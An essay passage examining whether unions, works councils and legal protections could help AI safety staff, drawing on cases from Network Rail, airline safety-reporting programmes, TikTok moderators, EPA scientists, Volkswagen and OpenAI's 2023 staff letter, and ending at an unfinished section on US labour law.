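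Network Rail, the public body that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, planned in 2022 to reorganise its maintenance teams. It wanted workers with broader skills, more monitoring by sensors, and fewer routine visits to the track. The RMT, the main union for these workers, said 2,500 safety-critical jobs were at risk and that passengers would be in more danger. Network Rail expected to cut fewer than 2,000 jobs, mostly through voluntary departures, and argued that workers would be safer if they spent less time near moving trains.

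The plan became part of a national dispute over pay and jobs, with strikes from June 2022. In March 2023, RMT members at Network Rail accepted a deal. Railway Gazette reports that it included more money, more back pay and a promise of no compulsory redundancies until January 2025. Network Rail also stopped making the offer conditional on the union accepting its maintenance reforms. The RMT said it would keep challenging the reforms, "including on safety".

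That concession was limited. Network Rail dropped its demand for the union's agreement but kept the reforms. The promise on redundancies protected people who wanted to stay, but the company could still leave a post empty when someone took voluntary severance. It could also change how often a team inspected a stretch of track without making anyone redundant.

The strikes are the most likely reason the union won what it did, since no accident or regulator's ruling explains the timing. Much of the pressure came from signallers, who belong to the same union and are needed to run most trains. Maintenance workers could not have stopped the railway nearly as quickly on their own. AI safety researchers would have the same difficulty, because a strike by the people who test models might even speed up a release. They would need support from the engineers who train the models and keep them running.

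The wider dispute ended in September 2024, two months after a change of government. RAIL (2024) reports that 88% of the Network Rail members who voted accepted a 4.5% pay rise for one year. The vote settled their pay but is not evidence that they approved of the maintenance changes.

The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, checks Network Rail's maintenance whether or not the union objects. In July 2025 the engineering consultancy Arup finished *Verification of Maintenance Volumes Access* (2025), an independent review of maintenance volumes and track access for the regulator and Network Rail. Such a review can examine whether planned work is realistic, which a union would struggle to do without the company's records.

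It is unclear how many of the threatened posts had been cut by 2026, or whether the track became less safe as a result. The RMT delayed compulsory job losses and kept its freedom to object, but there is no good evidence that it saved the inspections.

### Airlines that share safety reports with unions

Airlines have a more cooperative arrangement, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under which a company, a union and the FAA jointly review confidential reports from employees. American Airlines started the first in 1994. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the agency's guidance, it works as follows:

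1. An employee reports a hazard or a mistake, including their own.
2. A committee with one representative each from the company, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. It must exclude some reports, such as those that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.
3. The committee investigates and agrees on a remedy, such as retraining. It works by consensus, which means that every member can accept the result, even if some would have preferred another.
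4. If the members cannot agree on a report about an apparent violation of the rules, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept it.
5. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, provided the employee completes any remedy. The company may not use the report to discipline anyone, but it may use evidence it obtained independently.
6. If the problem lies in the company's own procedures, the committee recommends a change. The company may refuse, but the programme's manager records the reason in a database.

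The union helps decide how the committee treats an employee, but it can only advise on remedies that would cost the company money. Even so, a programme like this at OpenAI would have brought the two employees' warning about monitoring to a regulator before the Hugging Face incident.

Confidential reporting depends on pilots' trust, which several airlines lost. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in their airline's reporting programme in 2006, and programmes for pilots at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) says all the airlines and unions supported the idea of confidential reporting but disagreed about whether an airline should ever penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. According to NBC DFW, the pilots' union at American accused the airline of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses. American's programme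 ended during contract negotiations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008).

At the time, each programme expired after two years unless the company, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it, so either the company or the union could withhold renewal in a dispute. A safety manager at American thought the problems probably would not have arisen without the renewal rule. The safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, disagreed, arguing that people change jobs and their replacements have to build trust again.

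The pilots' decision to leave was more than a bargaining tactic, because many would have stopped reporting anyway if they believed the company would punish them for it. But in these lapses a union contributed to the loss of a safety function, and a works council or union trying to protect an AI safety team could do the same. If the same representatives negotiated both salaries and the rules for testing, either side might use the testing rules as leverage over pay.

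Delta and its pilots agreed in January 2009 to restore their programme in revised form, after more than two years without one. American and its pilots followed in March, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009). The FAA and the national accident investigators had publicly urged both sides to settle but could not force them to, so the outcome depended on the airlines and unions, though the publicity probably helped.

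The FAA has since removed the automatic expiry date. It now treats every programme as permanent and asks the parties to review it every two years. Any party may still withdraw at any time, for any reason. Pilots at Air Wisconsin did so in April 2011, accusing managers of interfering with the programme, according to Business Wire's *Air Wisconsin Pilots Withdraw from ASAP Program, Citing Management Program Breach* (2011).

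Most programmes seem to have avoided such breakdowns. Nearly 170 were running at the end of 2008, though pilots at four airlines had none. The FAA (2020) reports drawing lessons from more than 900 programmes set up over the years. These numbers show that companies and unions can usually keep the arrangement going, but they do not measure how many accidents it has prevented.

Boeing adopted a version of this system for its machinists in Washington state. Bloomberg's *Boeing Working With Union, FAA to Review Employee Safety Reports* (2024) dates the start of the collaboration to 2023, before the door plug accident. The committee reviews concerns that employees raise through Speak Up. Speak Up reports rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). Most of that increase probably came from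 the accident and Boeing's subsequent appeals to employees, rather than from the new committee.

SPEEA proposed a similar programme for engineers, pilots and technical staff on 31 January 2024. According to SPEEA's memo, Boeing replied with a version that would severely restrict the programme and limit oversight by the union and the FAA. A month later, the expert panel recommended that Boeing set up programmes at all its sites, but SPEEA was still asking for its own in 2025. Boeing had accepted joint review with the other union, but neither SPEEA nor the panel could compel it to do the same with SPEEA.

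## What happened when content moderators and government scientists were organised?

Boeing and Network Rail had recognised their unions for many years, and both answered to a regulator that could check their work. TikTok's content moderators, who find and remove harmful videos, had weaker support. In London, TikTok announced job cuts a week before moderators were due to vote on a union. In Berlin, moderators already had a works council and a union that called strikes, but they still lost their jobs. Scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a binding contract that protected people who reported interference with scientific work. This was closer to what an AI safety team would want, but the EPA ended it after less than fourteen months.

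Moderators resemble the people who run routine tests on AI models more than the researchers who design those tests. Moderators are numerous, and their employer can argue that AI now does their job. EPA scientists are more like the researchers, because their findings can delay or block something their leaders want.

### TikTok's trust and safety team in Berlin

In the summer of 2025, TikTok planned to replace its whole Berlin moderation team with AI and outside contractors (The Guardian, *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, 2025). Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working life, counts 150 jobs in that team and another 15 in a livestreaming team, out of about 400 in the city. According to Burke (2025), the moderators had apparently trained the AI systems that would replace them.

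The works council and the union ver.di took up the case. TikTok said it was discussing with the council a proposal to concentrate trust and safety work in fewer locations. ver.di wanted a collective agreement for the people who would have to leave. Net Influencer, a trade news site, reports that the union asked for severance worth three years' salary and a 12-month extension for each worker. ver.di accused TikTok of blocking talks on the agreement. TikTok had to consult the works council but not bargain with the union, so it could choose to negotiate with the council, which cannot strike.

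ver.di called a one-day strike on 23 July, which Desmarais (2025) covered. In late September the moderators struck for four days, according to Lomax (2025), in *Germany’s TikTok moderators laid off for AI demand compensation*. The dispute had also reached Berlin's labour court by August, as Zimmermann and Davies (2025), in *Berlin’s Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*, report. But a strike is a weak weapon for people whose employer has already decided to do without them. Each day they stayed away gave TikTok another chance to try out their replacements.

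*TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set* is the best available account of the outcome, but it is a short summary from the news aggregator Particle.news, so its details should be treated with some caution. An arbitration committee approved a social plan, the German name for a compensation package in large job cuts. Everyone would get at least €17,000, with more for longer service, €3,000 for each child, €5,000 for a disability and a bonus for agreeing not to sue over the dismissal. Some workers whose right to live in Germany depended on their jobs got a limited extension of their notice period. ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement.

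The minimum payment was less than eight months' full-time pay at Germany's 2025 minimum wage, far below the three years' salary that ver.di had demanded. Paying it to 150 people would cost €2.55 million, about 0.15% of the €1.7 billion that TikTok said it was investing in trust and safety that year. Extra payments for longer service and children would have raised the total, perhaps several times over, but not enough to make the company reconsider.

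Representation therefore won severance pay and probably some months of delay, but it did not save the team. The quality of moderation was not among the union's main demands. Its strike statement, published in English in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), criticised working conditions at the contractors, but the agreement the union wanted covered only the people leaving. The union could have asked TikTok to keep the moderators until tests showed that the AI handled German videos as well as they did. It is doubtful whether a German union may strike for this, since it concerns how the company runs its business.

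Moderators in Barcelona had even less influence over the company that used their work. They moderated Meta's platforms but worked for a contractor, Telus, which cut their jobs in 2025 because Meta had ended its contract. The main unions agreed a package for 2,062 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A smaller union, FIST, rejected it and in September 2026 asked a court to cancel the redundancies, arguing that they were retaliation for legal action that many of the workers had started over pay discrimination. A union for model testers at a contractor would likewise be negotiating with the contractor rather than the AI company that used their work.

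### TikTok's London cuts and the union vote

TikTok was already cutting jobs in Britain months before its moderators' planned union vote. In October 2024 it told at least 125 people in moderation and other safety roles that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). On 22 August 2025 it announced a much larger restructuring that put more than 400 London jobs at risk. Moderators were due to vote on 29 August on whether to unionise with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union.

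Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the workers, argues in its press release *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* that the vote explains the cuts. It cites TikTok's statement in June that it would add more than 500 jobs in Britain, and internal documents from May that planned for human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025. Both points are weaker than they look. The June statement, as Foxglove quotes it, does not say that the new jobs would be in moderation. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that the moderators lost their jobs shortly before Christmas, close to the date in the documents.

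TikTok said it wanted to concentrate the work in fewer places and rely more on AI. Quinn reports in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts* that TikTok told MPs the changes were "solely designed" to make moderation faster and more effective, and that about a third of the 400 jobs were in a team that provided services such as data labelling. The Berlin closure supports this account, because TikTok announced it that same summer even though there was no similar ballot to prevent there. But a company can have a genuine plan to cut jobs and still rush the announcement to beat a vote, and only TikTok's internal records could show whether it did so here.

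Two moderators began the first legal case, alleging automatic unfair dismissal and unlawful detriment, which means penalising someone for union activity. They asked for their jobs back and for lost pay. TikTok called the claims "baseless", according to The Independent.

Four content quality analysts brought another case soon afterwards. Their main job was to check moderation work that TikTok had outsourced overseas. Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* gives their version. In September 2025 TikTok created an AI data team with an almost identical job description and told all the analysts to apply. Union members applied, but TikTok accepted only non-members. It then made the remaining 11 analysts, all union members, redundant.

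If this account is accurate, a general move towards AI cannot easily explain what happened, since TikTok kept much of the work and changed who did it. A tribunal would still want to know how many people applied and how TikTok scored them, which Foxglove does not disclose. The four were not in the group that would have voted in August, so their case suggests that supporting union recognition for colleagues can be risky even for people who would not gain directly.

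Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed one of the four in November 2026, fifteen months after the announcement. No ruling on either claim had been reported by then. Even if the claimants win an order to reinstate them, they would return to a company that has reorganised its moderation without them.

So far, organising has not preserved the London team, and it is not clear that it made the cuts much harder for TikTok, but it did bring public scrutiny. After an open letter from unions and online safety campaigners, the House of Commons technology committee asked TikTok whether it had assessed the risks, which is roughly what a well-informed works council would have asked. TikTok replied on 7 November 2025 that its analysis showed a "positive impact on user safety". It did not share the data or the risk assessment, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok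 fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

TikTok (2026) later wrote to the committee that it had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. It removed 93% of them before anyone had watched, up from 80%. Removals did get faster, but these figures don't measure how many harmful videos TikTok missed or how many harmless ones it removed by mistake. They are also worldwide figures from a quarter in which many of the London staff were still employed, so they are a poor test of the cuts.

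The same letter describes the trust and safety department as independent, with sole responsibility for deciding what the platform allows and a head who reports directly to the chief executive. TikTok says it spent $2 billion on this work in 2025. On paper, the department kept its authority and budget but lost many of its staff. It is unknown whether users are less safe, and this is harder to find out without the moderators, who were the most likely to notice what the software missed.

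A recognised union could have bargained over the pace of the work. Moderators told Foxglove that they sometimes had as little as six seconds to judge a video, that software penalised them for pausing, and that they could not do the job properly at that speed. Such targets are an ordinary working condition, and they also affect how well moderation works. For AI safety staff, the nearest equivalent would be the number of days they get to test a model.

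### The scientific integrity clause at EPA

EPA assesses the dangers of chemicals and pollution and writes the rules that limit them. Its scientists work for presidential appointees. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the largest union of US federal workers, alleged that political appointees had distorted and silenced scientific work during Donald Trump's first term, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Union Deal to Shield Science From Politics as Election Looms* (2024). In 2019 the administration imposed a contract on the workforce. AFGE's Council 238 negotiated the first full replacement for that contract in 2024 (Government Executive, *EPA union ratifies contract to protect employees’ scientific integrity*, 2024). AFGE represented more than 8,400 EPA employees, according to EPA (2024).

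The new contract, EPA's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2024), took effect on 14 June 2024. Its second article covers anyone who collects, produces, uses or evaluates scientific data. Employees may report scientific misconduct, or a suspected breach of the agency's scientific integrity policy, to the appropriate official or legal body. Those who report in good faith "shall not be subject to retribution, reprisal, or retaliation by the Agency". The article also lets scientists submit papers for publication under the agency's review procedures, and requires EPA to tell them in writing if it refuses to let them attend a conference during working hours.

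Suppose a manager deleted a finding that a chemical was dangerous, the scientist reported it, and EPA then suspended her for a week. Under the contract, her case would have run as follows:

1. She files a written grievance within 30 days, usually with her supervisor. She may first try to settle the matter informally, but the 30 days keep running unless both sides agree to extend them.
2. The supervisor or another official with authority over the matter decides within 15 days. If nobody answers, the case moves up automatically.
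3. She has 15 days to take a refusal to a second official, who has 30 days to decide. She can ask for mediation before that decision.
4. The union has 30 days to call for arbitration. The scientist cannot do this herself, so she needs the union to think her case worth pursuing.
5. The two sides choose an independent arbitrator from a list of seven. The hearing should normally take place within 60 days, and EPA has to prove that it was right to discipline her.
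6. The arbitrator rules within 30 days of the close of the case, and can order back pay and remove the suspension from her record. In a dismissal case, the arbitrator can also order reinstatement.
7. Either side can challenge the ruling before the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees federal labour relations. The ruling does not take effect while the challenge continues.

If everyone used the full time allowed, the first six steps would take about six months from the day she filed, whereas the data protection officer at Leistritz waited four years for a final ruling. Much of the benefit is that someone outside EPA would decide and could see the evidence. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 had no such hearing before they lost their jobs.

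PEER, a group that supports public employees, announced in *EPA Union Wins Stronger Scientific Integrity Safeguards* (2024) that political interference with science had become an unfair labour practice. That probably overstates the clause in the union's contract, which forbids punishing people who report interference. To challenge the interference itself, the union would have had to persuade an arbitrator that the agency's scientific integrity policy was a rule "affecting conditions of employment". The contract article does not expressly require EPA to restore a deleted finding.

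The grievance procedure also excluded management decisions to make or end a temporary promotion, detail or reassignment. A manager could therefore have moved the scientist to another project for some months, and she would have struggled to contest the move under the contract. AI companies have similarly weakened safety teams by moving team members to product groups.

### How the contract ended

On 27 March 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that excluded many federal agencies, including the EPA, from the law on collective bargaining. The order relied on a provision that lets a president exclude an agency if its primary functions include intelligence, investigative or national security work, and if bargaining there would be inconsistent with national security. Unions sued, arguing that most of these agencies had little to do with national security and that the president was punishing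 the unions for opposing him.

Federal judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the order for many agencies in April and June, but appeals courts suspended both rulings. The Washington appeals court reasoned in part that the unions faced no immediate harm, because the government had told agencies not to terminate contracts while the litigation continued. The San Francisco ruling was suspended on 1 August. One week later, EPA told four unions, including AFGE, that it was ending their contracts and no longer recognised them, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Terminates Collective Bargaining Pacts With Workers’ Unions* (2025).

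Neither appeals court decision settled whether the order was lawful, and at the end of 2025 the contract was still not in force. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse the order, which would still have to get past the Senate and the president. The clause was meant to protect scientists under any administration, but it depended on a bargaining law that the president could exclude their agency from. Private employers have no comparable power to cancel a union contract before it expires, so an AI company's staff would be less exposed to this danger.

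In early July 2025, before it ended the union's contract, EPA put about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter accusing the agency's leaders of, among other things, ignoring scientific evidence. It later dismissed several of them. The contract protected good-faith reports to the "appropriate" official, and an arbitrator might have had to decide whether an open letter to the head of the agency counted as one. Public criticism is riskier under a clause like this than an internal complaint, which is a drawback for scientists who have already complained internally without result.

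The contract could not protect the research office either. EPA announced on 18 July, three weeks before it ended the contract, that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff and did much of the science behind the agency's rules. Federal labour law leaves an agency's budget, organisation and staff numbers to management. Even with the contract in force, the union would have been limited to bargaining over the closure's effects, as the machinists were at Boeing. EPA said it would continue research in other offices, including a new one inside the office of its administrator, the political appointee who runs the agency. Some of the remaining scientists would therefore work much closer to the leaders whose decisions their findings might obstruct.

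## Do organised workers put public safety ahead of jobs and pay?

When the machinists' union fought for Boeing's quality inspectors, it was also fighting for as many as 900 of its members' jobs. An AI company's safety staff might ask their representatives for something harder, such as support for delaying a model that most of their colleagues want to release. The main objection to relying on worker representation is that the representatives would side with those colleagues. The argument has three premises:

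1. Elected representatives follow the interests of the majority.
2. Most people at an AI company do not work on safety.
3. Most of them gain from faster development, or believe they do.

If all three are true, representatives will abandon the safety staff whenever safety conflicts with the majority's interests. They could even make matters worse, because managers could claim that the workforce had approved a release.

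The second premise is almost certainly true. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 people still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, when the company had well over a thousand employees. People disagree more about the third premise. In *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an online discussion, one participant who had talked to employees of the major AI companies thought they worried less about safety than their managers did. Another replied that managers have more reason to take risks, because the company collects much of the profit from a powerful model while everyone shares the danger. Both were giving impressions, but other industries offer some evidence of how unions behave when their members' interests differ from the public's.

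### Coal miners and nurses

The United Mine Workers of America worked hard to protect the miners who elected its leaders, and the mines it organised had far fewer deaths than non-union ones. It did much less to protect the public when its members' jobs were at stake. In 2015 the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations. The agency estimated that by 2030 the plan would prevent up to 3,600 early deaths a year, mainly because burning less coal also produces less soot and smog. The union went to court to overturn the plan, arguing that it would destroy coal jobs.

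Nurses have often bargained on behalf of their patients. In January 2023 about 7,000 nurses at two New York hospitals, Mount Sinai and Montefiore, went on strike for three days. Both hospitals had already offered a pay rise of about 19% over three years, so the strike was mostly about staffing. The nurses won staffing standards that an arbitrator could enforce with financial penalties. Later that year an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai to pay about $127,000 to nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who had worked understaffed shifts.

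Short staffing exhausts nurses and endangers patients, so the nurses did not have to choose between their own interests and the public's. A union at an AI company could likewise bargain for a minimum number of testers or testing days for each release. But nearly all the nurses in that bargaining unit cared for patients, whereas most union members at an AI company would not be testers and would have to wait for the testing to finish.

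### Volkswagen's employee directors

Employees at Volkswagen had much more formal power than a union usually wins. They elected 10 of the 20 members of the supervisory board, and the company's works council was unusually influential. Yet Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2007 to 2015. Software in at least 11 million vehicles hid nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 40 times the legal limit.

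CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016), by Charles Elson and two co-authors, blames the board's structure for the fraud. The family that controlled the company wanted to build the world's largest carmaker. Employees and the state of Lower Saxony, a major shareholder, wanted jobs, which growth would provide. The paper argues that the three groups' aims were so closely aligned that none of them monitored the others. When the board's chairman tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2015, the works council's leader backed Winterkorn, who kept his job until the fraud became public a few months later.

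Volkswagen's works council could oppose management. Board Agenda (2016) reports that it objected angrily in 2014, when Winterkorn promised to cut spending by €5 billion. Critics quoted in Gulf News' *A scandal rooted in a moribund corporate culture* suspected that the chairman preserved jobs in exchange for the employee directors' support for his other plans.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Elson and his co-authors criticise codetermination in general, and they concede that the fraud ultimately served nobody's interests. They give no evidence that any employee director knew about it, and the ten shareholder representatives also failed to stop it. Companies can also commit this kind of fraud without employee directors. Fiat Chrysler's American arm, which had no comparable group of them, pleaded guilty in 2022 over its own diesel emissions fraud.

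The Volkswagen case therefore shows that giving employee representatives half the seats on a board doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for the facts, though it doesn't prove that employees who know the facts will choose growth over public safety. Employee directors at an AI company would need regular reports directly from the safety team, without management reviewing them first. They would also need to want those reports, which is less likely if the colleagues who elected them are impatient for a launch.

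### Karen Silkwood and the fuel rods

Kerr-McGee, an American energy company, ran a plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel rods for a government test reactor. Its employees belonged to the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union. On 27 September 1974, union representatives took complaints about working conditions to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the nuclear industry. One of the representatives, a laboratory analyst named Karen Silkwood, was also collecting evidence that the company had falsified quality records for the rods.

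Silkwood died in a car crash on 13 November, on her way to meet a union official and a New York Times reporter. The highway patrol called it an accident. The union alleged that another vehicle had pushed her off the road and that some of her documents had disappeared. According to *The Karen Silkwood Story*, an account by the union's successor, the USW, the documents proved that Kerr-McGee had falsified the records.

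Official investigators found less than that. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed their work in 1975. Of the union's 39 complaints about working conditions, 20 had at least some substance, and three of those involved violations of the plant's licence requirements. As for the quality records, one analyst admitted retouching photographic negatives of weld samples with a felt-tip pen. He said he was hiding marks made in the darkroom so that his supervisor would not make him redo the work.

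A government task force then concluded that the rods met the required standard. Its members all came from the agency responsible for the reactor programme or from that agency's contractors. The agency had a reason to keep Kerr-McGee in business, because the company's price was about 20% lower than that of the only other supplier. Kerr-McGee had also written that it did not want future contracts unless the government charged or cleared it. The task force told GAO that this had no influence on its findings.

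The union risked its members' jobs. Both suppliers had said they would have to close their plants if they got no further orders, and an allegation of falsified records could have led Kerr-McGee to lose those orders. But the union was also trying to survive. Some employees had petitioned in September to leave it, members voted in October to keep it, and talks on a new contract began in November. One of the regulator's internal documents noted this timing, and also that the union had not used its monthly safety meetings with the company to raise any of the complaints about working conditions.

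The union may well have been sincere about the complaints while also finding them useful. Its evidence came from a few activists and from confidential informants whose interviews it recorded, so the case is weak evidence of what most members wanted. The union's main contribution was to help a committed minority reach a regulator and a newspaper without first winning a vote on the issue.

The union was less able to protect that minority. In January 1975 it complained that Kerr-McGee had asked employees to take lie detector tests to find out who was cooperating with investigators, and had moved several employees to an isolated warehouse. It also said the company had then dismissed a former union committee member and given the chairman of the local union the dirtiest job in the plant. The labour relations board dropped its inquiry into these complaints to avoid interfering with a possible FBI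 investigation.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how quickly an AI company's workforce can organise. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The staff had no union, but their threat to leave worked faster than any strike described so far.

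They overruled non-profit directors whose job was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors. Employees had accepted the same priority. In 2019 OpenAI asked them to sign a pledge that the founding charter "always comes first" (Fortune, 2023).

The letter should not be read as a vote against safety. The board's only public explanation for dismissing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a board that had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. In their letter, staff accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". Even Ilya Sutskever signed, although he co-led the Superalignment team and had helped to dismiss Altman. Some employees presumably thought that OpenAI's collapse would not make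 anyone safer.

Money also mattered. Employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that the investors had not yet sent the money and that the deal would almost certainly collapse without Altman. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on a Business Insider report, quotes one employee as saying that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". Wccftech, a technology news site, reported that some staff felt pressure to sign the open letter.

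A letter that colleagues and managers can see is a poor measure of opinion, and a secret ballot might have produced a closer result. Still, it is hard to imagine any body elected by those 770 people supporting the board. If directors ever dismiss a chief executive for overruling a safety team, they will need to explain the decision to staff quickly, or staff may organise against them.

### How shares change the choice

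AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, which usually vest, becoming the employee's property in stages over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the shares that haven't vested. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years, and the company's value doubles in the first year. At the end of that year, she owns shares worth $1 million and would give up another $3 million by leaving. If a delayed release then cut the company's value by 5%, she would stand to lose $200,000 even if she stayed.

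The first effect makes it expensive to resign in protest or risk dismissal. The second gives her a personal reason to oppose a delay, and it applies to safety researchers as much as to anyone else. A union that represented her would have the same incentive, because a slower release could cost its members more than they would gain from a good pay deal.

OpenAI also used shares to keep former employees quiet. People who left risked losing shares that had already vested unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said the company had never taken any shares back, but Fortune (2024) quotes Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, as saying he signed only to keep his. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose his shares.

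Shares can also make people bolder. A researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to be fired, which most factory workers can't. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff had pushed pay packages for the best researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, with favourable vesting schedules. This gives a few people great influence over their employers, but it does little for a tester on an ordinary salary whose shares have mostly not vested.

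### What AI staff say they want

The largest recent petition suggests that many AI staff are worried about the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, has 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world needed to coordinate to slow down the AI race.

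But the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now, and employees did not have to defy management to sign it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and that both companies endorsed it. The statement also does not show how many employees saw it and chose not to sign.

The statement also describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. An employee could sign it in good faith and then vote against a delay at their own company because they expect a rival to move ahead. A union at a single company would face this problem in every dispute about a release. A union that covered several companies might avoid it, but no company would want to be the first to sign an agreement with that union.

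In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), more than half thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their job by 2030. Only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. The sample was 1,334 employees, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). People who expect AI to do their job have a reason to want slower progress, but they also have a reason to earn as much as they can first. The survey's main findings don't show which motive is stronger, because they cover what employees expect rather than what they want.

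Staff actions are perhaps more informative. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a California bill on independent audits. OpenAI attributed its positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned and criticised the company's safety practices. Google DeepMind staff in London began a union drive partly over military uses of their work.

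These people were trying to protect outsiders, so the third premise is too sweeping. But Curi describes the most influential of them as a small group of elite researchers whose power comes from being hard to replace. In a union election, each would have one vote, the same as a salesperson or a recruiter. Representation by headcount might therefore give the most safety-minded researchers less influence than they already have, unless it also protected the many colleagues who are easier to replace.

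### Protection without a sympathetic majority

The best reply to the objection is that safety staff can benefit from rules their colleagues want for other reasons. Most employees want protection from arbitrary dismissal. If a union won a clause that allowed dismissal only for a good reason and sent disputes to an independent arbitrator, the clause would cover alignment researchers even if no one else cared about alignment. A participant in the first discussion argues that job security could make employees more willing to raise safety concerns even if the union did not prioritise safety.

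There is some indirect support for this. In American workplaces where unions narrowly won elections, complaints to safety inspectors led to more inspections afterwards, which suggests that people complain more when they have protection or help. But those complaints were mostly about dangers to the workers themselves. Colleagues might give less encouragement to someone reporting a danger to the public.

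In *Unions for AI safety?*, another online discussion, the author argues that what matters is whether having to bargain with a union would make a company more cautious, even if its workers are no more cautious than their managers. Bargaining takes time and forces managers to explain themselves, but a union that wanted a faster release would have no reason to use that time to examine the model. Another participant warns that companies may stop hiring safety-minded applicants if they come to see them as people who slow things down.

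Safety staff could also have their own bargaining unit. Thirty researchers could then elect someone who understood their work and negotiate over testing time without needing 3,000 colleagues to agree. Like Network Rail's maintenance workers, they would have little power to strike on their own, and management could shrink the unit by moving people out of it. This would work best if their contract also let an arbitrator enforce promises about staff and computing power.

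A reserved seat on a works council or board would keep safety and alignment teams connected to the rest of the workforce. There is a precedent in German law, which reserves one of the employee seats on large companies' supervisory boards for an executive. One member can ask questions, obtain documents and make sure that colleagues hear about a risk before they vote, but the others can still outvote that member every time.

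How much support safety staff could expect from a general union probably depends on what management does to them. The following is a judgement from these cases rather than a measured result:

| Management's action | Likely support from colleagues | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses a researcher | Strong | The same could happen to them |
| Dissolves the team | Moderate | They will defend the jobs, but perhaps not the team |
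| Cuts its computing power | Weak | They may get the processors themselves |
| Removes its access or right to sign off | Weak | Their own work may go faster |
| Overrules its findings | Weak, unless the danger is obvious | A delay could reduce the value of their shares |

Computing power is the hardest of these for a union to handle. When OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests for processors, other researchers were competing for them. A union that took up the team's case would have been asking some of its members to give up processors they wanted for their own projects. In the United States, a union must represent everyone in its bargaining unit fairly, but it has wide discretion over which demands to pursue and could lawfully leave this one out.

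## What can staff at American AI companies do together, with or without a union?

Most employees of American AI companies have no union contract, and their employer can usually dismiss them for any reason that no specific law forbids. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets private-sector employees form a union and bargain through it. It also forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish employees for acting together over working conditions, with or without a union. The law calls this protected concerted activity.

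The classic example of action without a union is a 1962 Supreme Court case, which Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* uses to teach the subject. Seven workers walked out of a Baltimore machine shop on a bitterly cold day after its furnace broke down, and the company, Washington Aluminum, fired them. The Court held that the National Labor Relations Act protected the workers even though they had not made a specific demand before walking out.

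Model testers who jointly protested against 80-hour weeks before a launch would have similar protection, as would researchers who signed a letter against a colleague's dismissal. A researcher who complained alone, without speaking for colleagues or trying to involve them, usually would not be protected.

### Which safety staff the Act covers

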